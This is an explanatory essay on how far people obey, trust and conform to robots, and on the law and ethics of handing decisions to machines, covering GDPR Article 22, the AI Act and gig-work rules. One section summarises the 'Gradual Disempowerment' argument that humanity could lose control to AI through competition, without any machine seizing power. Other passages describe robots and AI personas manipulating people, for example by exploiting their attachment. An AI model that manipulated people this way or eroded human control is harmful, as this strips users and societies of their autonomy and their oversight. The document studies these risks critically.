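In the experiment reported in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the conference room door, the robot stood there, brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way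 the volunteer had come in.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it fail to find a conference room a few minutes earlier. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a group of only 13 could all follow the robot even if as many as one person in five would generally refuse. Even so, the robot influenced those 13 people far more than the researchers expected.

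Following the robot was not necessarily foolish. There was smoke in the corridor, the robot's label suggested it had been built for this purpose, and there really was an exit at the back. The more worrying results came from smaller exploratory studies, which bring the total to 42 volunteers. Some people followed the robot even though an experimenter had told them it had broken down. When it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture, some still followed its directions, and most people did not leave by the safe way they had come in. Those who did not leave that way include anyone who stood in the corridor unsure what to do, so the result does not show that most people chose the dark room, as later retellings claim.

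Georgia Tech's researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure". The volunteers seem to have treated it as a theoretical authority. Wagner said that people believe such machines "know more about the world than they really do". Such trust resembles automation bias, except that nobody had asked the volunteers to check the robot.

Fear may have contributed. In the same group's earlier simulations, where nobody felt at risk, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that frightened people may also be glad to shift responsibility to the robot.

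The volunteers faced the smoke alone, so they had nobody else to copy. In a later simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people could follow the robot or groups running towards a different exit, and most followed the groups. The researchers turned to virtual reality partly because convincing fires are hard to stage, according to *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022). But if people follow a faulty robot because they feel in danger, experiments in virtual reality may not show the effect.

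### Doing what a robot supervisor says

Researchers at the University of Manitoba tested whether a robot could keep people doing a task they wanted to stop. They asked participants to change file name endings from "jpg" to "png" by hand. The first batch had 10 files and later ones had 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, with a limit of 80 minutes.

The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) describes an experiment in which a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat supervised half the participants, and a Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice, supervised the other half. When someone tried to stop, the supervisor first said, "Please continue. We need more data." If the person insisted, the demands became firmer, up to "The experiment requires that you continue." Under the human supervisor, 86 per cent of participants kept working to the end, compared with 46 per cent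 under the robot.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended this work to other machines. Obedience rates were 38 per cent for a disc-shaped robot like a vacuum cleaner and 50 per cent for a computer server with lights. They found no effect of the machine's body, or of whether people thought it was autonomous, and suspected that its apparent status mattered more. This study comes closest to testing Scheutz and Crowell's claim and is evidence against it, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

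A Polish team repeated the task with the larger humanoid robot Pepper in a study published in 2025. SWPS University reports that 63 per cent of participants obeyed the robot and 75 per cent obeyed a human. People also renamed fewer files under the robot, an average of 224 compared with 355, and took longer over each one, an average of 82 seconds compared with 23. A few very slow participants probably raised the average time, since the number of files should have fallen further if everyone had slowed down that much. Still, a manager who judged the robot only by how many people stayed at their desks would miss the fall in output.

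The gap was wider in other tests. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured how long people continued after a coach urged them not to stop. Civilians lasted about 21 minutes with a human coach and under 10 with a robot. Military cadets, whose training might make them more obedient, lasted about 28 minutes with a human coach and between 8 and 11 with robots.

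These tasks did little more than bore participants. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether people would hurt someone on a robot's orders. It used a milder version of Milgram's experiments, with fake electric shocks and the supposed victim in the next room. The procedure now stops at the tenth button, marked 150 volts, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. Twenty people took orders from a professor and twenty from a robot. In each group, 18 pressed all ten buttons.

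The equal scores do not show that a robot has as much influence as a professor. With groups of twenty, a true difference of almost 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Comparing two people or machines also cannot reveal much if nearly everybody obeys whoever is in charge. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, again found that 90 per cent of people went to the tenth button in the usual version of the procedure.

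Much of the pressure in all these studies may have come from the laboratory. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of Milgram's original conditions, with 740 participants, and found that obedience varied with factors including the experimenter's legitimacy. Participants in the robot studies presumably knew that a university had put the robot there, so they may have been obeying the university, much as pilots who follow TCAS are obeying the aviation authorities.

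It is less clear whether people obey robots outside the routine of a laboratory. In 2018 Agrawal and Williams stationed a robot as a guard at the exit of a building. About 60 per cent of people obeyed it, although nobody had told them it was entitled to give orders. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes the results on robots' authority as mixed, and cites research in which people were less willing to comply with punishments from a robot.

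### Pressure from a group of robots

A robot can also influence people without telling them to do anything. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer aloud. The right answer was obvious, but participants went along with the group about a third of the time.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the experiment with robots. Of 60 adults, a third did the task alone, a third with three human actors, and a third with three small humanoid robots. On 12 of the 18 trials, the actors or robots all gave the same wrong answer. The actors made adults markedly less accurate on those trials, but the robots had no detectable effect.

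The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school, alone or with the robots. On the trials where the robots were wrong, the children with robots were less accurate than the children on their own. Of the mistakes they made on those trials, 74 per cent matched the robots' answer. They did no worse on the other six trials, so the novelty of sitting with robots does not explain the result.

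Vollmer and colleagues did not test children under pressure from other children, which would have been difficult to arrange, so the experiment doesn't show whether robots influence children more or less than classmates do. The children may also have deferred to the adult who brought the robots, though that would still be a way for a robot's owner to influence them. Adults might respond differently to robots their own size.

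### A robot in charge and a robot that helps

*Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) tested whether people are more likely to take a robot's advice if it is in charge. Thirty-two volunteers did difficult memory and attention tasks with the robot Pepper. Each gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Half met only Pepper, which ran the session. The others met Saunderson, who ran the session and presented Pepper as a helper.

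The helper robot was more persuasive than the robot in charge. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* puts the helper's success rate at around 60 per cent with both men and women, while the robot in charge persuaded only about 25 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. Saunderson thought people may not have accepted the robot in charge as a legitimate authority, or may have felt it threatened their autonomy.

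Each condition had 16 people, so the separate figures for men and women are based on very few. The two conditions also differed in more than Pepper's role, because the volunteers who met Pepper as a helper had also met a human researcher who vouched for it. Pepper was more persuasive when it offered money for right answers than when it took money away for wrong ones. But the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes a procedure in which the rewards came first, so people may have tired of Pepper's advice by the second round.

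### Why the experiments point different ways

The studies measured different things, which helps explain their different results. Saunderson and Nejat measured whether people believed a robot's suggestions. The file-renaming studies measured whether people obeyed a robot's instructions, which they can do even if they think the instructions are pointless. A robot boss may therefore be able to keep people working but be bad at convincing them that its suggestions are right.

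Whether people follow a robot also depends on what they already know. Adults looking at Asch's lines could see the right answer, so only a wish to fit in could have changed their minds, whereas the volunteers in the smoke did not know which exit was safe. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) summarises research in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but conformed to robots more when they were unsure, for example when judging emotions. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* cites evidence that people use computers, robots and humans about equally as sources of information, but that pressure to fit in comes mainly from humans.

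The finding that half of people obeyed a robot is less alarming given that more than four-fifths obeyed an actor in a lab coat. The smoke experiment had no human guide for comparison, so it shows how many people followed this robot but not whether they would have put less trust in a human guide who had got lost.

Recent studies have not settled these questions. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), an experiment on conformity, had 17 participants, who were students and researchers invited in person from the building where it took place. Most of these experiments also lasted a single session with an unfamiliar robot. A robot that has lived with a family for three years might have much more influence, because they are fond of it, or much less, because they know its faults.

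### Robots that nudge people towards fairness

Researchers usually treat this influence as a danger, but some have proposed using it. In *Robotic Nudges* (2016), Jason Borenstein, an ethicist, and Ronald Arkin asked whether companion robots should nudge their users to behave more justly. They took their idea of justice from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that everyone should have the same basic liberties and a fair chance at desirable positions, and that other inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off.

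Suppose two children are playing beside a robot, and one has all the bricks. The robot could turn towards the child who has none and look disappointed until the other shares. A defender of this design could point out that the robot will affect the children whatever it does. If it plays happily with the child who has the bricks, it rewards him for keeping them. Borenstein and Arkin noted that designers already build products to influence behaviour, but did not think this settled whether doing so was right.

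Someone also has to decide what counts as fair. A follower of Rawls might want the bricks shared out, while another philosopher would first ask who owned them. Parents have the standing to teach their own children to share, and they can choose a robot that helps. The manufacturer doesn't have that standing, least of all over an adult who bought the robot as a companion and not a tutor. If the company chooses which idea of fairness its robots encourage in millions of homes, it may change what a whole society thinks is fair without anyone having agreed to it. Moor's worry about computers deciding people's basic values would then apply even though the robots had made no formal decisions.

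A child who shares only to cheer up a robot may stop when the robot is out of the room. A robot that says "She hasn't got any bricks" gives him the actual reason to share, and would probably be a better teacher.

Robots may not be very good at moral correction. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* cites an experiment in which many people ignored a robot that told them off for looking at their phones as they walked. Briggs and Scheutz have studied robots that protest with displays of emotion when someone gives them an unethical order. Such protests are easier to justify than a general programme of moral improvement because they concern something the person has asked the robot to do. But a display of distress is misleading if the robot feels none, and the robot could avoid this by plainly refusing and giving its reasons.

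### Whether telling people is enough

An obvious remedy is to tell people what the robot is doing. A man who knows that his robot serves him fruit to reduce his sugar intake can ask for cake, change the setting or decide he likes the arrangement. If he consents, the company's nudge becomes closer to a plan of his own.

But some influence still works after people know about it. U of T Engineering describes an earlier study by Saunderson and Nejat in which two robots competed to influence 200 people's decisions about a jar of jelly beans. Emotional and logical appeals worked best. According to Popular Science, people were more likely to help a robot that said it would be happy or sad, even though they recognised that it had no such feelings. Similarly, the Georgia Tech volunteers followed a robot even after the experimenter told them directly that it had broken down.

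Disclosure can also be too vague to help. *A Matter of Height* (2025) describes a test of whether a tall robot could get people to answer more of a 300-question survey than a short robot could. A notice saying "This robot may try to influence you" would be true of both robots, but people would not learn from it that the robot's height was part of the method.

### What conversational software adds

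Most of these robots had a few scripted lines, whereas current conversational software can argue about almost anything and play several characters at once. According to research cited in *More Isn't Always Better*, a group of personas run by large language models can encourage people to donate if the personas share the participants' identities. This resembles the pressure in Asch's experiment, since people go along partly out of a sense of belonging. Studies comparing the persuasiveness of language models and people have given inconsistent results.

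The finding about donations concerns software without a body, so it does not show how persuasive the same software would be in a household robot. The body might make it more persuasive, as Scheutz and Crowell would expect, or it might put people off, as Pepper did when it was in charge. The finding also does not show how a machine could affect someone's opinions over years. Still, designers should not assume that robots will be bad at persuading people. A household robot might combine skilful argument with detailed knowledge of its owner's habits, and it would be around its owner every day.

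### Limits that do not depend on authority

Disclosure should come first, although it is not enough. A robot's operator should have to tell people who controls it, what it is meant to get them to do and who profits if they comply. Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts* includes a warning that banks and restaurants can use social robots without any oversight where money is at stake. If a bank's robot recommends a loan, customers should at least learn that the robot is selling it. A regulator could check whether the disclosure works by asking customers afterwards what they thought the robot was for.

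Companies should also not exploit attachment. Young (2021), in *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you*, warns that human-like design can make robots "dangerously persuasive". A rule could forbid companies to use their customers' affection to get money, personal data or more of their time. This would preserve a good deal of harmless pleasure that a ban on lovable robots would take away. A robot dog could still wag its tail when its owner came home, but it could not whimper when she tried to cancel the subscription. A care robot that asks a dehydrated woman to drink "for me" is a harder case, because the appeal is for her benefit and may work. But the same words would work just as well to make her take a sedative that suits the night staff, so the people responsible for her care should have to approve each such appeal.

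Children need more protection than notices can give them. The evidence from Vollmer and colleagues covers only ages seven to nine, and susceptibility seems to change quickly with age. *Who will you imitate?* cites research in which three-year-olds preferred to trust a human over a robot, while seven-year-olds tended to prefer the robot. Until there is better evidence, it would be sensible to keep advertising out of children's robots and to let parents and teachers see what the robots recommend. Classrooms should not use groups of robots that could back up one another's wrong answers.

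Finally, people should have a right to be left alone. A customer can walk away from a robot in a shop, but a care-home resident or a warehouse worker often cannot. When a robot makes an ordinary request, such as offering someone a phone contract in a station, it should accept the first refusal and not follow the person. This rule would exclude the four increasingly firm demands that the Manitoba robot made. A robot guiding people out of a real fire could reasonably ask again.

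## Who may hand authority to machines, and what the law forbids

Anyone who has to live or work with a robot has reason to ask who gave it its job and whether that person had the right to do so. People are freest to delegate decisions about their own lives. A woman who lives alone may let a robot plan her meals, wake her at six and refuse to fetch biscuits after 9 p.m. She doesn't have to prove the robot is more competent than she is, because she bears most of the consequences and can cancel the arrangement.

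Her power to cancel is essential. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. The biscuit rule is harmless even if the robot ignores her pleading at ten o'clock, because she can change it the next morning. If she told the robot to run her life permanently and ignore every later instruction, she would be close to the case Mill ruled out.

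Anyone who delegates decisions about other people needs some authority over those people. An employer's authority comes from the employment contract and covers only the work. A warehouse manager may tell staff which aisle to clear, so she may let a robot choose the aisle. She has no authority over how they vote, so she cannot delegate that to a robot. A hospital may let a machine schedule an operation, but only the patient, if competent, can consent to the operation. Officials have the least freedom to delegate because their powers do not belong to them personally.

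### When an official lets a machine decide

Courts in England and countries with similar legal systems presume that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again, a rule known as *delegatus non potest delegare*. If Parliament gives a power to a building inspector, it presumably wants the inspector to use it personally, and people who object to the decision know whom to challenge. A statute can displace this presumption, expressly or by implication. Since the Carltona case of 1943, for example, English courts have accepted that civil servants may take most decisions in a minister's name, because no minister could take them all and the minister still answers for them to Parliament.

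Suppose a statute lets a building inspector close any building he considers dangerous. He sends in a robot that photographs the cracks and gives the building a score out of 100. If he treats the score as evidence, as he would a surveyor's report, the decision is still his. But if he tells his office to close every building that scores below 40 and reads nothing himself, he is probably acting unlawfully.

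If a public official lets a robot make a decision for him, a lawyer could argue that he delegated a power he had no right to delegate. Since a robot cannot hold a public power, she could also argue that he failed to use his judgement. English courts also object when officials follow a policy so rigidly that they won't listen to anyone with something new to say, such as a building owner who repaired unsafe stairs that morning.

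Requiring a human mental process behind every legal decision does not always protect the citizen. In 2014 an Australian tax official used a computer template to send a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter that appeared to say a lump sum would settle his debt, including the interest. He paid, and the tax office later asked for more interest. In 2018 the Full Federal Court held, by two judges to one, that the letter contained no decision about the interest because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The dissenting judge thought this idea of a decision would fit badly with governments' growing use of automated systems.

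Legislatures can explicitly authorise machines to make decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions that would otherwise fall to an officer, provided that an officer is responsible for operating it. Since 2017 Germany's law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automatic decisions, but only where another law permits them and the authority has no discretion. The German rule would let a machine calculate the fee for a building inspection but not judge whether the building was dangerous, while a clause like the British one would allow both.

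### Danaher on rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that public decisions can lose legitimacy even when the law allows machines to make them. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. He does not mean that computers seize power, and he sets worries about privacy aside.

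Danaher adapted an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good results make government legitimate, and some people know better than others how to achieve them, it seems to follow that those people should be in charge. Estlund rejected that conclusion because citizens must be able to accept a procedure for reasons they can understand. Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place:

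1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's ability to do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve books with books and toys with toys. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to any free space and records its place by barcode. This is more efficient, but workers need the software to plot a route to the goods. They know what the system is for but could not keep track of it themselves. He fears that people could lose their understanding of public decisions in the same way.

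Danaher thinks that when the state can coerce people, they should be able to examine and criticise the factors its programs use. A rough understanding, such as knowing only that a program picks out likely tax evaders, is in his view not enough. He doubts that governments will manage to insist on readable programs, given commercial secrecy, software that learns its own rules, and the layers of older code beneath any new program.

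Danaher finds the usual remedies inadequate too. Human reviewers help only if they understand the system, and citizens would then depend on the small class of people who do. He also considers giving everyone a personal AI adviser, but the human-computer chess teams of the time suggest to him that such advisers would teach people to defer to the machine. Top players could be a handicap on those teams because they second-guessed the computer.

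The requirement that people understand the procedure is ambiguous. If it means that every citizen must be able to follow every decision, hardly any modern state is legitimate, since few people could explain how an office calculated their pension. Danaher replies that dependence on experts is a compromise, not something to value. But governments can realistically meet a weaker requirement, that someone independent can examine a decision and challenge it on the citizen's behalf. This requirement would still rule out a robot inspector whose scores nobody could check.

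*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) treats Danaher's argument as the leading attempt to explain why rule by algorithm would be illegitimate. Lack of understanding cannot be the whole explanation. If a property company put a robot barrier across a public road with the rule "residents only" painted on it, everybody would understand the rule, but the company would still have no right to close the road.

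### Lazar on what power needs

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) can explain what is wrong with the barrier. Lazar argues that one agent has power over another if it can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires. He thinks such power needs justifying even when people use it well, because it can restrict individual freedom, place some people above others and stop a community from governing itself.

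Lazar sets "what", "how" and "who" standards for using power. People must use power for justified ends. They must follow proper procedures, which for those who govern include treating like cases alike, giving reasons, and letting others contest decisions. They must also have the authority to use that power within the institution concerned.

Lazar's example of missing authority comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Apple and Google controlled the phone software that contact-tracing apps needed to work well. They chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual tracing by health officials. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he argues that public health authorities should have made the choice.

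Delivery robots could raise a similar complaint. Suppose a company programs its robots to expect pedestrians to step aside, and deliveries are quick and nobody is injured. Five such robots are a minor nuisance, but with five thousand, a few managers have in effect made a rule for everyone who uses the pavement, even if each pedestrian loses only a second or two. Lazar holds that the more pervasive an institution is in people's lives, the more important it is that authority over it comes from them, so the city council should set the rule. No particular number of robots marks the point at which it has to.

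Automation can also strengthen a power someone already has. Lazar mentions software that disables a car when the driver misses a lease payment. The lender could already try to collect the debt, but that took time and usually involved a person who might listen to the driver.

Lazar suggests that a system may exercise power itself if it learns its own rules and acts too fast for anyone to control effectively. Even then it would have no authority, because an owner who loses control of a robot has not given it the right to direct anyone.

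### Whether machines treat people more equally

Officials with discretion can be opaque and unfair too. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Danaher quotes, argues that automation protects minorities by limiting human discretion and the unconscious bias that comes with it. He suggests that people in a privileged majority may prefer human profilers because they expect the bias to favour them.

A robot at a road junction can report everyone who crosses the stop line, whereas a police officer may let off a driver who reminds him of his son. The city can publish the robot's rule. It can also run the software on ten thousand recordings to see whether it treats cyclists from one district differently, a test it cannot give an officer.

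The gain in openness depends on having a rule that people can read. A robot that has learned to pick out "suspicious" visitors may have no such rule, although outsiders can still count how often it stops different groups. Danaher does not endorse Zarsky's argument, because programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks care could reduce those biases.

A biased program also affects more people than a biased officer does. Lazar discusses COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The head of the company that makes it can influence thousands of cases across many courts by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Zarsky's argument is therefore most convincing for simple rules that independent testers have checked, such as the one about the stop line. Even then, someone must be able to cancel the fine of a driver who crossed the line to let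 an ambulance through.

### Delegations that are hard to take back

A community can make a series of sensible delegations and still end up with an arrangement it would never have chosen. Suppose ten hospitals in a region replace their porters with robots, and each plans to hire agency porters if the robots fail. The plan works when only one hospital needs help. But when a faulty update stops all the robots at once, all ten hospitals call the same agency, which no longer has enough porters because the hospitals' switch to robots left it with little work for years.

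The way a building is organized can also make a delegation hard to reverse. If Amazon switched off its storage software, it would have to re-sort the stock before anyone could find things by category. The power to withdraw a delegation is of little use if withdrawing it would cause too much disruption. A regulator could test whether hospitals can manage without robots by making each one run a ward without them for a day every year, and could limit how many hospitals depend on one supplier.

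Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They are concerned with AI in general, including machines that replace workers and soldiers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
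2. AI may come to do most of this work better or more cheaply, and competition will press companies and governments to let it.
3. As these systems need people less, people will have less influence over them.
4. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others, for example because companies that profit from automation can lobby for weaker laws.
5. Humanity could therefore lose control permanently, even if no machine ever tried to seize it.

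They note that about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, which gives workers much of their power as consumers. They also expect people to stop training for jobs that machines may soon do, which would make the machines harder to replace. Robots matter most in their discussion of force. A government that relies on human soldiers and police has to consider that they may refuse an order, but it could worry much less about this if machines did the work.

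In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues is largely technologically deterministic, meaning that it treats technology as the main cause of social change. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance and political conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

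Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. They and Jedlička therefore disagree mainly about how strong the resistance would be. San Francisco dropped armed police robots after a week of protest, which supports Jedlička's view, but stopping a machine that nobody yet depends on is much easier than removing one that runs the hospitals.

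The claim that people lose influence when they are less needed is also open to doubt. Kulveit and colleagues support it by pointing to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their taxpayers. But Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were well established before it found any. If so, the rules a society adopts before it depends on machines may matter a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear, and nobody can test such a large forecast in advance. Their points about competition and lost skills are still good reasons to be cautious about any delegation that would be hard to undo.

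### Bans on purely automatic decisions

Legislators began restricting automatic decisions decades before robots were widely used outside factories. Under France's data protection act of 6 January 1978, courts could not base a decision that involved assessing a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for the decision. The act also gave people the right to learn and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

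The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the weaker version of the rule to all member states, and it was in force when the roboticists met in Genoa. Danaher quotes Article 15, which gave every person the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing of data". The right covered decisions with legal or other significant effects if the processing evaluated something personal, such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. There were exceptions for some contracts and for decisions authorised by law, as long as safeguards protected the person's interests.

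The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018, and its Article 22 still covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Such a decision, if it has legal or similarly significant effects, is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, put her side of the case and contest the result. She can also complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

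Companies have an obvious way round the rule, which is to have an employee click "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only produced a score and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

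In February 2025 the same court dealt with commercial secrecy, one of the obstacles Danaher had named. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation they could understand of how the assessment had used their data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

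Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a robot guard that rates visitors could be making the decision itself if the human guard nearly always ejects people it rates badly. It is less clear that being ejected from a shopping centre is a serious enough effect to count.

Governments have since moved to loosen these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automatic decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general ban in the British version of the GDPR and allowed automatic decisions, subject to safeguards that include human intervention on request. It kept a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

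### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design and use AI systems, rather than giving people a right to refuse particular decisions. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and some police work.

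Human supervisors often miss a machine's mistakes, so it matters what counts as oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight meaningful only if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and rejects supervision that is a "merely procedural formality".

Article 14 binds the companies that supply these systems, and national authorities enforce it. Anyone affected by a decision can complain to those authorities. For most of the listed uses, they can also ask whoever used the system to explain the system's role in the decision. But Article 14 doesn't give them the right to have a human decide.

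These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. This amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

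The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and two of them concern influence. If significant harm is likely, companies may not use AI that distorts people's behaviour through deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploits weaknesses due to age or disability. A companion robot that talked a confused man into giving away his savings could break both rules. A robot that pretended to be hurt until he bought a better subscription probably would not, because the harm is too small.

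### Dismissal by software

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes it as banning "firing by algorithm" by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, workers can also have a human review significant decisions and can contest those that affect their working conditions.

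Another part of the directive stops companies from disguising their control over workers by delegating supervision to software. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the law presumes a worker is the platform's employee if the platform directs and controls the work, and that automated monitoring and decision-making count as evidence of control.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had fully done so by then, although several others already had some of the rules. According to Human Rights Watch, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. Until national law contains the directive, a courier generally cannot enforce it against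 a private company, but she can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer who relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate its output, and may not use any output that the person cannot corroborate. The employer must also give the employee written notice, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

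Corroborating an output is harder than approving it, because the reviewer has to point to evidence. But the act lets her use the same data the system used. If a faulty sensor recorded that a worker stood idle for an hour, that record will seem to confirm the system's output unless the reviewer also asks a witness.

The act does not define "primarily", and it gives dismissed workers no separate right to sue, although they may try to bring claims under another state law. California's labour commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring and independent contractors. The act therefore does not protect self-employed drivers in California, whereas the European directive's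 rule on closing accounts covers self-employed people.

### What a robot does with its body

The No Robo Bosses Act covers systems that produce a score, a classification or a recommendation, and despite its name has little to do with robots. Most of the European rules on automatic decisions likewise concern someone's job, credit or legal position, and were not written with physical robots in mind. In the warehouse with driverless trucks, EU law could treat events on the same floor very differently.

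| What happens to the worker | Main EU rules | What they offer her |
|---|---|---|
| Software dismisses her because a robot logged long pauses | Article 22 of the GDPR | A ban on the decision or, under some exceptions, a human review |
| A robot makes her wait ten minutes at the crossing | Machinery and workplace safety law | A safe machine, but no review of the decision |
| A driverless truck injures her | Safety law and product liability law | Possible compensation afterwards |

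The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, contains the main design rules for such robots. A machine that changes its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Its safety software must record data about its decisions, and regulators can ask to see that data. An autonomous mobile machine must let a supervisor stop it remotely.

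The regulation, like EURON's 2006 recommendations, is mainly about whether the machine is safe. It doesn't list which decisions about people a safe machine may make.

The AI Act would have added to these rules, but the 2026 amendments moved machinery to the part of the Act where most of its requirements do not apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the official reason was that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. A robot that also evaluates workers can still fall under the Act for that use.

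Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* criticises the change because AI in machinery increasingly does what mechanical guards or human judgement used to do, and its failure could kill someone. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, the new arrangement is meant to keep an equivalent level of protection for health and safety. If it does, workers may be no more likely to get hurt. But Article 14 of the AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, such as dignity and privacy, and equivalent protection for health and safety does not replace that.

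A lawyer might argue that Article 22 of the GDPR covers a robot's movements. A care-home robot that recognises a resident's face and keeps the door shut has processed her personal data, with a significant effect on her. But a human review could come too late to help her, and a driverless car should not wait for a human before it brakes. Laws against assault and false imprisonment also restrain people who use robots to hurt or confine others, though courts usually apply them after the event.

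A right would help the person facing a robot only if they could use it on the spot. Legislators could require any robot that orders, delays or blocks people to tell them whom it is acting for and to connect them immediately to someone with the power to let them pass.
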